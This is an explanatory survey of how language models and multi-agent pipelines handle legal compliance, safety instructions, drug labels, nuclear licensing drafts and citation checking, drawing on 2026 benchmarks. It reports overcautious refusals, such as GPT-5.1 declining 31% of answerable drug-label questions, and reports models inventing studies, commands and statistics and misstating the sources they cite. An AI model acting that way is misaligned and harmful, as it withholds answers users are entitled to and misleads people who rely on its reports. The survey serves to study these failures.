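AIReg-Bench also leaves out most of the steps in the gas example. Every system was high-risk by design, every document was written from the provider's point of view, and the models received the one article they had to apply. The models never had to work out a company's role or find an exception in another article.

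*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) covers the first of these steps, sorting AI systems by risk level. It provides a dataset for testing how well software does this, and uses a retrieval-based system as a baseline. Experts who reviewed Cappelli and colleagues' compliance checker found it strong on the Act's central obligations but weaker on questions that were highly technical or involved several regulations.

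The newest model named in any of these tests is GPT-5.5, from the second quarter of 2026. The AIReg-Bench results only include models up to 2025, and its excerpts reflect the law as of September 2025. Newer models would probably score higher, but higher scores are harder to interpret when the benchmark is the median of three people who disagree.

### Whether the verdict depends on the rule

A model can reach the right verdict without using the rule it was given. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verdict Without the Rule*. They gave five models a case description and a rule, and asked whether the case complied. They then kept the case the same but deleted the rule, replaced it with one from an unrelated field, or reversed its obligations by turning "must" into "must not". The 3,946 cases covered 20 fields, including data protection, finance and cybersecurity.

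The four general-purpose models were right 90% to 92% of the time when given the correct rule. Deleting the rule changed only 5% to 8% of their verdicts and moved their accuracy by less than four percentage points. Replacing it with an unrelated rule changed 8% to 12% of verdicts, and reversing it changed 6% to 14%.

The fifth model, Llama Guard 3, is a safety classifier that normally checks text against fixed categories such as violent crime. It was right 51% of the time and labeled nearly everything "compliant". Sadhu and colleagues had adapted it to a task it wasn't trained for, so its score is weak evidence of how well models built for compliance work perform.

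The verdicts likely stayed the same for two reasons. The descriptions came from enforcement records and may make the outcome obvious. Most readers, for example, could guess that secretly selling medical records violates a privacy law without reading the law. The model may also have learned the rule in training, which becomes a problem when the law changes. A model that doesn't use the supplied text would keep applying the AI Act's old deadlines even if the pipeline had retrieved the amended ones.

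Sadhu and colleagues disclose a serious flaw in their study, which is that their standard prompt cut every rule off after 300 characters. If they had used the first sentence of the AI Act's Article 27, the prompt would have included the exception for gas supply but not the words that require an assessment. Some verdicts may have stayed the same because the important part of the rule was already missing. The models, all from 2024, are also small or old by current standards.

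The models did respond to the rule in some cases. For each general-purpose model, deleting the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one in between 94 and 187 cases. In those cases, substituting an unrelated rule changed at least 73% of the verdicts. This is partly because the cases were selected for verdicts that were already sensitive to a change in the rule. In a separate test on contracts, where the answer depends more closely on the wording, changes to the rule altered 32% of the largest model's verdicts.

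Sadhu and colleagues gave models the full text of the rule and had them quote the relevant clause before giving a verdict. This didn't reliably improve accuracy, and one model did significantly worse on the cases the change was meant to help. A quotation before a verdict is therefore poor evidence that the verdict depends on it.

A tool can have the same problem and still get a perfect score. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes a tool that checks texts against 13 Canadian, Quebec, municipal and international legal documents. It classified all 15 test texts correctly. But the scoring model received the same short summary of three passages for every text, so it usually had to judge without the relevant provision. The violations were also blatant. In one text, a government threatens cyberattacks and says it will block humanitarian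 aid. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault note that, even with this result, the tool's true accuracy could be as low as 80%, and that they have no evidence on borderline cases.

A company can test its own pipeline more rigorously by changing the rule so that the advice should change too. The EU toy regulation excludes puzzles with more than 500 pieces. If someone edits the retrieved text to read "more than 700", the pipeline should now classify a 600-piece puzzle as a toy. If it still reports the puzzle as excluded, it is not applying the text it was given.

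## Turning legal and technical requirements into safety instructions

Legal advice usually ends by stating a duty, such as assigning someone to oversee a gas network's AI system. That person needs to know what to do when a reading looks wrong. A safety instruction has to give the threshold and its unit, the conditions in which it applies, and the order of the steps.

The law often leaves numerical requirements to a technical standard. ASTM, which publishes the American toy standard, sells copies and offers a read-only version online, but a pipeline may be unable to access either. It will probably then rely on a free summary, such as the CPSC page that gives two different thicknesses for the same plastic film.

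*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing AI advice in industrial plants, evaluates the action a model proposes as well as its answer. A model can diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend a step that the evidence doesn't support, that the operator has no authority to take, that procedure forbids, or that wouldn't physically work. An action that fails any of these checks is rejected, however well it does on the others. This is stricter than the partial credit common in legal tests. The first release has only two plant profiles, both written by the project, so it can't yet show how often models fail.

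### From a regulation to a worker's instruction

The American regulation on confined spaces, 29 C.F.R. 1910.146, protects people who enter places such as storage tanks. It treats the air as hazardous if oxygen is below 19.5% or above 23.5%, or if flammable gas exceeds 10% of its lower flammable limit, which is the lowest concentration that will burn. Toxic substances have their own limits. The regulation also fixes the order of testing. A worker's instruction for a tank that may contain methane could read:

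*Before entering, test the air with a calibrated meter for oxygen, then flammable gas, then toxic gas. Stay out and call your supervisor if oxygen is below 19.5% or above 23.5%, if flammable gas is above 10% of its lower flammable limit, or if any toxic gas is above its exposure limit.*

Suppose an agent shortens a condition that applies when methane is above 10% of its lower flammable limit to "if methane is above 10%". The lower flammable limit is about 5% of the air by volume, so the real threshold is about 0.5%, and the shortened version sets it 20 times too high. A worker following it could enter a tank with 6% methane, which a spark would ignite. A reviewer who only checks that the 10% figure appears in the regulation would approve the instruction.

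The order of the tests also matters because most combustible gas meters need oxygen to give reliable readings, according to an appendix to the regulation. If a worker tests for combustible gas first in a tank with little oxygen, the meter may show a safe level when the level is dangerous. A pipeline that turns the rule into an unordered checklist of three gases removes this protection, even if it keeps all the numbers the same.

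Separate thresholds can also miss a combined hazard. For mixtures of air contaminants, another American workplace rule, 29 C.F.R. 1910.1000, divides each concentration *C* by its limit *L* and adds the results:

C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ ≤ 1

When three solvents are each at 40% of their limits, the fractions add up to 1.2, so the mixture breaks the rule even though each solvent is well within its own limit.

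Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a related problem, using 60 scenarios and 1,800 queries. When a single sensor was over its limit, the models scored between 0.975 and 1. When several sensors were high but still under their limits, no model gave a precautionary warning, and scores on two other measures ranged from 0 to 0.21 and from 0 to 0.59. Iqbal describes them all as near zero, which doesn't fit a score of 0.59. Because no reading crosses a limit in these scenarios, whether a warning is due is partly a matter of judgement. But a model that only compares each reading with its own limit would also get the solvent example wrong.

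### Reading drug labels

A drug label is the long official document that tells doctors how to use a medicine. FDA staff who assess generic drugs against the originals consult these labels every day. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, developed with FDA reviewers, that tests how well language models read the labels. The reviewers favoured questions that could affect how someone uses a drug. For example, the benchmark includes a question about how food changes the absorption of Zorvolex, a painkiller, because the answer can determine whether a patient should take it on an empty stomach. It leaves out a question about whether the drug causes cancer in mice.

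The benchmark has 17,223 questions on 700 labels. Models wrote the questions from passages of the labels, and software filtered them. Some questions need one section of a label and others need two. The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, with different amounts of help. These are the models' average scores:

| What the model received | Correct, one section | Correct, two sections |
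|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 22% | 34% |
| The whole label | 53% | 40% |
| Only the relevant passages | 79% | 74% |

Xiong and colleagues attribute the drop between the last two rows to the difficulty of reading long documents. Accuracy fell as labels got longer, but the average label has only about 7,700 tokens, which is short for a current model. GPT-5.1 also did better on two-section questions without the label (52%) than with it (46%), so length can't be the whole explanation.

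One likely reason is excessive caution. GPT-5.1 declined to answer 31% of the two-section questions, although it had been given the label, which contained the answers.

The grading probably lowered the scores as well. The reference answers come from one or two passages, so a fuller answer drawn from the whole label can count as wrong. People checked 19 of the one-section answers and accepted 12. The model judge had accepted only 8 of those 12, and none of the other 7. The 53% is therefore probably too low, though 19 answers are too few to correct it with. The citation scores have a similar weakness, because labels often repeat a fact in several sections and the answer key may list only one of them.

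Another 3,935 questions had no answer in the label, and the models were supposed to say so. Nine models did this at least 96% of the time, but Claude Opus answered 23% of these questions. The more cautious models often declined questions that the label did answer. GPT-5.2, for example, declined 21% of the answerable one-section questions and 37% of the two-section ones. Both mistakes are dangerous in a patient leaflet, because a model might invent advice about food or report that the label has none when it does.

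### Hazard analysis

Before engineers write instructions for a plant, they must work out what can go wrong. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team examines each part of the design and asks what would happen if, for example, the flow in a pipe stopped or reversed. The team then lists causes, consequences and safeguards.

*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) found that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios that models produced were semantically valid, so an engineer would have to discard or rewrite most of them. These percentages measure precision, not how many real hazards the models missed.

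The models also strongly favored procedural safeguards. For example, a model might suggest an instruction to check the pressure every hour where an engineer might prefer a relief valve that opens automatically. A pipeline that writes safety instructions from such an analysis could give workers a long, accurate list of procedures when the plant needs a physical safeguard.

Other tests had similar results but give less detail. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out two other kinds of hazard analysis on their own. Both had weaknesses, though ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* uses 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios, and concludes that current models are far from reliable enough for safe laboratory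 work. The HAZOP study appeared in February 2026 and Kaya and colleagues' paper in 2025, so neither covers models released later in 2026. Newer models may do much better, but that needs testing on real plant designs.

### Elsa at the FDA

The FDA launched Elsa, an AI assistant for its own staff, in June 2025. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) lists its intended uses, which include summarizing reports of side effects, comparing drug labels, reviewing clinical trial protocols and choosing sites to inspect. Xiong and colleagues tested a task similar to comparing labels, but they didn't test Elsa. The FDA has switched the underlying model from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini, so staff experience with an early version may not apply to the current one.

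The reported errors date from Elsa's first two months. In June 2025, some employees found the tool accurate and helpful, while others said it could give wrong answers (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*). The next month, three employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones (Engadget, 2025, *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*). These accounts are good evidence that errors happened, but they don't show how often. They also don't show that an invented study affected a drug decision, although fabricated references have reached published health policy.

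Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, replied that he had not heard those specific concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. The health department, which oversees the FDA, told Engadget that CNN had taken the agency's information out of context and had relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version of Elsa.

Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, had made a stronger claim in June, telling a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate", according to Regulatory Focus' trade-press report *FDA* (2025). He then clarified that this held only when staff used Elsa with document libraries and it had to cite them. Without the libraries, it could hallucinate like any other model. Even the narrower claim is too strong, like LexisNexis's promise about its linked citations, because a model can still misdescribe a real document.

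FDA staff now rely on these tools more. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. testified in spring 2026 that over 90% of the agency's reviewers were using AI, according to the law firm Sidley's note *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months*. Elsa 4.0, released in May 2026, can generate documents, search the web and query a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data systems. In its announcement, the FDA promises that human experts verify "all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation", but it doesn't give an error rate or say how long the checking takes.

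The larger harms are still forecasts. Athni warns that an error could now spread through several stages of a review, that reviewers could lose skills they no longer practise, and that sudden staff cuts could leave too few people to check the output. The last worry has some basis, since the health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and later rehired some. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that Makary and Walsh have both left. The acting commissioner says AI is still a top priority, but it is less clear who now oversees its use across the agency.

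### Nuclear licensing documents

Companies that want to build a reactor in the United States must explain its safety to regulators in great detail. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) spent more than 250,000 staff hours reviewing one application from NuScale. The Department of Energy (DOE) has therefore tried using AI to convert safety documents written for its own approval process into NRC licensing documents.

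*The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that Gordian, a retrieval-based tool from the company Everstar, produced a 208-page chapter of a licence application in about a day. The DOE says a team would normally need four to six weeks. Experts had written step-by-step instructions for the tool, including instructions to cite its sources and check its own work. An expert who reviewed the chapter said it was what one would expect of a first draft.

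However, the tool had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. As in the methane example, a draft could include the correct number but misstate what it means. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally reaches 750°C and must never exceed 900°C. If the draft gives 900°C as the top of the operating range, operators could follow their instructions exactly and run the reactor with no safety margin.

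The draft also had gaps, which the DOE's spokesperson called "a direct reflection of the inputs, not a failure of the tool", because the source documents were preliminary. That reasonably explains the missing information, but not the confusion between limits and ranges. The spokesperson also said Gordian could find inconsistencies that human reviewers might miss. The DOE now plans a separate tool for recording and resolving discrepancies. Nuclear News doesn't report how many errors the draft contained, so the time saved is much better documented than the draft's quality.

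Regulators also use AI. Graham (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* that the NRC's deputy chief AI officer credits AI with shortening reviews. Slides on the NRC's website list plans to use AI in inspections and in acceptance reviews of applications. Shorter reviews are not evidence of greater accuracy, and they could become a problem if the applicant's and the regulator's tools overlook the same things.

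In the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Guerra and Khlaaf question the claimed benefits of AI-written licensing documents and warn that AI companies' investments in nuclear firms may create conflicts of interest that weaken safety culture. These are also forecasts, not reports of errors in a licence.

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough test planned at Idaho National Laboratory. A Microsoft tool would write the preliminary safety analysis for a reactor test facility that already has an approved one. Evaluators would look for factual errors, omissions and inconsistent units, and check whether repeated runs produce the same content. Nuclear safety analysts who did not work on the approved analysis would then score the draft against it. Later, DOE staff would carry out a mock review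 of a version in a different format.

The plan makes the tool's job easier because the team will choose the source documents for each section using the approved analysis and advice from the people who wrote it. A company applying for its first licence has no finished analysis to guide that choice. If it forgets to supply a calculation or a design report, the tool may write a fluent section that omits the hazard described there, and this test wouldn't show how often that happens.

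## How errors enter when findings pass between agents

When a finished memo gives the wrong deadline, the reader usually can't tell which agent made the mistake. The searcher may have misread a page, the researcher may have merged two sources, or the orchestrator may have dropped a condition while assembling the memo, and each of these errors needs a different fix.

### Testing each agent against its own inputs

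Hirsch and colleagues locate errors by comparing each agent's output with what that agent received, not with the original web pages. The test assumes the inputs are correct, so an agent that repeats an earlier mistake passes, and the mistake counts against the agent that introduced it.

For each sentence that needs a citation, a model judge (GPT-5 mini) looks for supporting passages in the agent's inputs. If they don't fully support the sentence, the judge labels it a hallucination. If they do, the judge sets aside any passages that came without a citation. If the remaining passages don't fully support the sentence, the judge labels it as relying on uncited input. Otherwise, the judge checks whether the sentence's own citations are missing or incomplete. Each sentence gets only the first label that applies, so an invented claim with no citation counts only as a hallucination.

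Suppose a researcher's note gives 1 August 2030 as the date the new EU toy rules apply and links to the regulation. If the orchestrator writes 2029, that is a hallucination. If it gives the right date without the link, the citation is missing. If it adds an American rule from another note but links only to the EU regulation, the citation is incomplete. If the researcher's note never had a link and the orchestrator repeats the date, it is relying on uncited input.

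To check the method, two graduate students labelled each of 50 sentences from one of the systems, and a third person settled disagreements. The method gave the same label as the people for 76% of the sentences, but with a sample this small, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 64% to 88%. The method's kappa was 0.62, somewhat lower than the 0.71 between the two students.

The judge's instructions count a sentence as fully supported if the inputs support most of its information, so a sentence that states a legal rule correctly except for one missing condition could pass. The tests also exclude tables, the usual format for a survey of state laws.

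### Mistake rates by agent

Hirsch and colleagues tested Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three top-ranked open-source systems on a deep research benchmark in May 2026. They used 20 of the benchmark's questions and sampled up to ten sentences from each agent per question. The questions covered general topics, such as Warren Buffett's letters to shareholders and Japanese consumers' views on food safety, rather than law, so the rates below may not hold for statutes.

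| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Searcher, summaries of one page | none | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Searcher, summaries of several pages | 62.0% | none | none |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner | 22.0% | not tested | none |
| Reporter, which drafts the chapters | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

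The agents that worked on one page at a time made the fewest mistakes. Their findings have only one possible source, so the software can attach the citation automatically. An agent that merges several pages has to track which page each fact came from, and it can also combine parts of two facts into a claim that appears on neither page. For the jigsaw puzzle, it might combine the British definition of a toy with the European start date.

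The scoring and the choice of models probably exaggerate this difference. Extracts are tested only on whether the page supports them, while a researcher's notes have to pass all the tests above. AI-Q also uses a small open model as its researcher and the much stronger GPT-5.2 as its orchestrator. TrajectoryKit uses one small model throughout, and its one-page summaries had about 16 times the error rate of MS-Agent's. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effects of model and role.

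Extracting findings from single pages isn't enough to answer most legal questions, because an agent still has to combine a rule with exceptions stated elsewhere, such as the EU's exclusion for large puzzles.

### Where the errors in a final report begin

Many mistakes in an agent's notes never reach the reader, because the orchestrator uses only some of the notes. Hirsch and colleagues therefore also worked backwards from the finished reports. They started with sentences that the cited sources didn't support and tested the orchestrator first. If it passed, they tested the agent that had supplied the passage, and so on back to the original web page.

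In AI-Q, 84.7% of errors began at the orchestrator, 14.8% at the researcher and 0.4% at the searcher. In MS-Agent, about half began at the orchestrator and about half at the reporter. In TrajectoryKit, all errors began at the orchestrator.

The AI-Q result looks odd because its researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as its orchestrator. Part of the explanation is that the trace stops at the first failing agent it reaches. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the trace attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors in which the orchestrator made a mistake, and the notes it received may also have been wrong.

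Most of the orchestrator's errors were also fairly mild. Only about 60 of its 200 errors in AI-Q were hallucinations, and the rest were citation problems. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited its own internal notes by code numbers that mean nothing to a reader. TrajectoryKit was much worse, with hallucinations making up 95% of the errors in its reports. It often attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source. Its overall report quality score was still competitive with MS-Agent's, so no one could have spotted the hallucinations from that score.

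Some errors passed through several agents and could become harder to spot on the way. In one AI-Q run, the researcher agent invented a procedure for resizing a group of Google cloud servers on a schedule, including commands that don't appear in the official documentation it cited. The orchestrator turned this into a general recommendation to schedule such changes and kept the link to the documentation. An engineer who tried the invented commands would probably have found the mistake within a minute, but the vaguer recommendation is harder to disprove.

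An early hallucination could also misdirect the rest of the research, but this seems to be rare. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested six deep research systems, five of them commercial, on 100 questions chosen because they tend to provoke hallucinations. This effect could be measured in five of the six systems, and in those only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps rested on an earlier hallucination.

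### Two repairs

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with the page extracts that the notes cited. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without a citation.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Extracts in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
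| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |

(Citation precision measures how well the citations in a report support the sentences they are attached to.) Overall report quality stayed about the same.

These gains are uncertain. Each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so a gain of five points could be partly chance. Without a repair, AI-Q's recall was 58.7% on the first 20 questions and 64.5% on all 50, a larger difference than either change produced.

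The added instruction also changed the mix of errors. Sentences with no citation fell from 48% to 13%, but the orchestrator's citation errors overall fell only from 70% to 60%, so other kinds of citation error must have taken up a larger share, perhaps because the orchestrator added incomplete citations. The researcher's share of the errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%, as one would expect if the orchestrator's mistakes had been hiding some of the researcher's.

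For legal work, replacing notes with extracts seems better because extracts keep the statute's own words, but it discards whatever the researcher worked out about how the provisions fit together.

### Errors during a legal agent's run

*LexAgentHallu*, by Zhou and colleagues, tests AI agents on legal questions. Each system uses one model for the whole run, so no findings pass between agents, but each step still builds on the earlier ones. The benchmark sorts errors into 19 legal types, such as inventing a statute or giving the wrong deadline, and eight process types, such as misreading a search result or settling on an answer before considering the alternatives. One slip can produce both kinds of error, for example when an agent misreads a date and then calculates the wrong deadline.

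The benchmark has 3,414 questions on Chinese law. Zhou and colleagues ran them on 18 systems: five models in each of three agent designs, plus three specialized legal agents. The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro in a design that alternates between reasoning and using tools, made at least one error in 89.0% of its runs, and the worst did so in 98.7%. Of the best system's runs, 88% contained a legal error and 62% contained a process error.

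A law firm shouldn't expect errors in 89% of its everyday questions, because Zhou and colleagues kept a closed question, such as a multiple-choice item, only if six other models had failed it on all four attempts. But this filter can't fully explain the high error rate. They chose the open questions without requiring earlier failures, yet nearly every run on open tasks such as case analysis contained a legal error, compared with 82% on questions of legal knowledge. Open tasks also call for longer answers, which offer more chances to make a mistake.

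The model judge may also have inflated the rate. It agreed with legal experts on 87% of its decisions, but it makes a separate decision for every type of error that could apply, so false alarms add up. If 12 types applied to a flawless run, and the judge had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

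An agent can make a legal error and still choose the right option. On the closed questions, 68% of the runs that ended in a correct answer contained at least one legal error, and 37% contained a process error. The share with legal errors varied little between systems, from 61% to 78%, while the share with process errors ranged from 7% to 85%. The choice of model and agent design therefore affects process errors much more than legal errors.

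A correct finding can lead to errors later if the reason given for it is wrong. Suppose an agent correctly tells a publisher that the new EU toy regulation won't cover a 600-piece puzzle, but says this is because the EU exempts all jigsaw puzzles. The publisher then applies that reason to a 300-piece puzzle and sells it without the required documentation. The same kind of error can occur in a pipeline if an orchestrator reuses the researcher's reason in another part of the report.

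The 68% is probably higher than it would be for ordinary questions. A correct answer to a closed question can be a lucky guess, and lucky guesses tend to make up a larger share of the correct answers on questions that six models got wrong.

However, Zhou and colleagues count a dropped exception only if it makes the final answer wrong, so the figure leaves out the rest. Those are among the more important errors for a company that will reuse the advice.

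### Errors about which source outranks which

One of Zhou and colleagues' legal types is the hierarchy error, which includes applying a local regulation in place of a national statute that overrides it. The strongest link they found between different groups of errors connects this type with confused doctrinal positions, where an agent mixes the prevailing legal view with a minority one or switches between them. They measure the link by its lift:

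Lift = P(both errors) / (P(first error) × P(second error))

The two errors had a lift of 7.07, meaning that they appeared in the same run about seven times as often as they would by chance.

The lift of 7.07 sets an upper limit on how common each error can be, although it doesn't give the actual rates. Two errors can't occur together more often than the rarer one occurs, so the more common one appears in at most 1 / 7.07, or about 14%, of runs. Hierarchy errors therefore account for only a small part of the 89%.

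Zhou and colleagues suggest that both errors come from the same failure to work out how the sources rank. That is plausible, but the errors may also occur together because they are possible in the same questions. Many questions involve no conflict between sources and no competing doctrines, so neither error can occur in them. If both were possible only in the same seventh of the questions, and were otherwise unrelated, the lift would still be 7. Under either explanation, a reviewer who finds one of these errors has good reason to look for the other.

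### One exception through three summaries

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, an agent quotes the rule that a loan contract is formed when the lender provides the loan, but leaves out the qualification "between natural persons". A company could then apply a rule about loans between individuals to its own borrowing.

In a pipeline, the same thing can happen gradually. Suppose three agents in turn summarize Article 27 of the EU's AI Act for the gas contractor, which needs no impact assessment because critical infrastructure is exempt:

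| Agent | Summary, each citing Article 27 |
|---|---|
| Searcher | Private providers of public services must assess certain high-risk systems before use, except in critical infrastructure. |
| Researcher | Private providers of public services generally need an impact assessment. |
| Orchestrator | As a private provider of public services, you must carry out an impact assessment. |

The researcher's summary is accurate because "generally" allows for the exception. But the orchestrator sees only the word "generally", not the exception itself, and changing it to "must" looks like a small edit. All three agents might pass if each were tested against its own inputs. Checking the finished citation against Article 27 would be more likely to catch the mistake.

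If each summary keeps the exception with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that it survives all three is:

0.95³ ≈ 0.86, or 86%

Even fairly careful agents would lose about one exception in seven over three steps if each step independently kept 95% of them. The 95% is only an illustration, and the steps are unlikely to be independent.

Some exceptions are easier to lose than others. Suppose 90% are so prominent that every summary keeps them, and each summary has a 50% chance of keeping each of the rest. The first summary still keeps 95% on average, but about 91% survive all three because most of the fragile ones disappear early. One loss can also make the next more likely. Once a summary has reduced "except in critical infrastructure" to "generally", the next agent is more likely to drop the qualification altogether.

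In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) made a similar measurement by passing general factual claims through five successive summaries and checking whether each version still meant the same as the original. In chains that used one model throughout, 74.7% of claims kept their meaning after the first summary, and 68.9%, 65.8%, 64.0% and 62.7% did after the next four. If every summary had lost claims at the same rate as the first, only 23% would have kept their meaning after the fifth.

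A chain of five different models did much worse, ending at 31.3%. Over half of the total loss happened at the fourth model, where the figure fell from 79.3% to 41.6%. One unreliable agent can therefore matter more than the length of the chain. The order of the models never changed, though, so the fourth may also have received unusually difficult text. All five models were small, and the measure counts added details as well as lost ones, so these percentages don't measure how often legal exceptions are preserved.

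Claims can also become more certain as agents repeat them. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) describes a trading agent that found a news item about the deaths of six American soldiers and shared it as a fresh escalation. A second agent published the claim as its own, and a third used it in its reasoning. A fourth agent checked and found that the deaths had happened months earlier, in March. The correction came seven and a half minutes after the first post. The claim was missing its date, and pipelines lose the same information when they treat an expired rule as current.

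*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a later checker who receives only the polished answer can't see how uncertain the earlier steps were.

In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), hallucinations became less common as text passed from agent to agent, but factual accuracy and answer quality also fell. A chain that removes doubtful claims can apparently remove useful content too, which in a legal memo could include an exception to a rule.

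### Keeping the source within reach

The most direct remedy is to let later agents see the original text. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the agents had to discover. Eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters, enough to state all the rules. After eight rounds, the chain had typically learned only about as much as a single agent with full memory had after four.

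The models included GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so this problem isn't limited to old or small models. Between 87% and 89% of the correct facts in one of their notes carried over to the next note. If the steps were independent, 66% to 70% of facts would remain after three steps.

Liu then let each agent read the record of every earlier round before writing its note, which was still limited to 300 characters. In the ten games where each model had lost the most, this recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Asking for a more careful or structured note made little difference, because the agents hadn't yet worked out which observations mattered and so didn't know what to keep.

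A legal search agent can be in the same position. If its task is to find the duties of private companies that provide public services, and it hasn't been told that this company supplies gas, the exception for critical infrastructure looks like a minor detail. The agent may leave it out of its findings, so a later agent that knows the company supplies gas may not learn that the exception exists.

Cao and Dou tried passing along a record of each claim's source, evidence and history. In the single-model chains, the share of claims that kept their meaning through all five steps rose from 63% to 97%. The agents may have been copying earlier wording instead of summarizing it, but readers often want statutory language copied.

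Checks between agents can also help, although the best-known figures overstate their benefit. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong numbers in a four-agent pipeline that wrote financial reports. Without any checks, 61% of them reached the final report. With a check only at the end, 58% did, and with a check after every handoff, 16% did. But the final check could only detect errors, not correct them, so it had almost no chance of improving the report. The software also compared the numbers with reference answers, which a company asking a new legal question doesn't have.

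Their results give another reason not to multiply probabilities. The three checks caught 75%, 52% and 11% of the errors they were looking for. If the checks had been independent, together they would have caught about 89%. They caught 77%, two percentage points more than the first check alone, because the later checks mostly found the same errors again. Three agents that read the same summary of Article 27 would probably have the same problem, since none of them would see the exception.

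If the orchestrator in the gas example had received the text of Article 27, its input would have included the exemption for critical infrastructure when it wrote "must". It might still have ignored the exemption, as STARA's model did when it quoted Michigan's date limit and then reported the expired rule.

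## Checking the citations in a finished report

Readers of a report rarely have the record of every step needed to trace an error back through the agents. They can still compare the report with each source it cites, and software can do part of this work. Checking that a source exists is quickest, but it doesn't catch cases where the report misstates a source or applies it wrongly, which are the errors most likely to remain after retrieval.

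### Existence, fidelity and applicability

*LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divides citation checking into three tests. A citation passes the existence test if a checker can find the cited law, article or case. It passes the fidelity test if the report describes that source correctly, including its conditions and exceptions. It passes the applicability test if the source supports the particular claim that cites it.

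Each test gives a score between 0 and 1. A statute gets full marks for existence if the cited article exists and the law is in effect, and half marks if the law has expired or has not yet taken effect. Leaving out a key condition halves the fidelity score, and contradicting the source reduces it to zero. A source that supports only part of the claim gets half marks for applicability. The trust score of a report with *N* citations is the mean of the products:

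Trust = (1/N) × Σ (E × F × A)

Suppose a report for the jigsaw publisher states that the new EU toy regulation doesn't cover jigsaw puzzles. It cites Annex I and correctly adds that the annex excludes puzzles with more than 500 pieces. The annex exists and the regulation is in force, so E is 1. The description is accurate, so F is 1. But the annex supports the claim only for puzzles with more than 500 pieces, so A is 0.5 and the citation scores 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the report had also omitted the 500-piece condition from its description, F would fall to 0.5 and the score to 0.25.

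If the report's other nine citations are flawless, its trust score in the first case is 0.95. The mean hides the one citation that could mislead the publisher, so a reviewer also needs the individual scores.

Li and colleagues found real examples in reports by a Qwen deep research system. One report said that a Chinese court had treated a transfer of land-use rights within a family as a gift contract. The judgment exists, but that was one party's argument, which the court rejected. Another report claimed that the ordinary rule on revoking gifts doesn't apply to a house given away in a divorce agreement, and cited Article 186 of China's Contract Law. That article lets donors revoke a gift before the transfer, with a few exceptions, none of which mentions divorce. Read alone, it suggests the opposite of what the report claimed.

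### More citations, more errors

Li and colleagues built the benchmark's 72 research tasks from a pool of 13,622 Chinese legal research documents, keeping those that cited at least one case and five statutes or other rules. Each system received a research question with its subtopics laid out, so the test doesn't show whether a system would identify the right issues itself. Software then extracted the citations and looked them up in legal databases, and a model judge compared the reports with the sources.

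In the results below, coverage measures how fully a report addresses the requested topics. Evidence support measures how much legal authority the report provides, whether or not it uses that authority correctly.

| System | Coverage | Evidence support | Trust | Citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deli, deep research | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 11.7 |
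| DeepSeek | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 8.5 |
| Deli, legal assistant | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 7.9 |
| Qwen, deep research | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 19.2 |
| Farui | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 5.0 |

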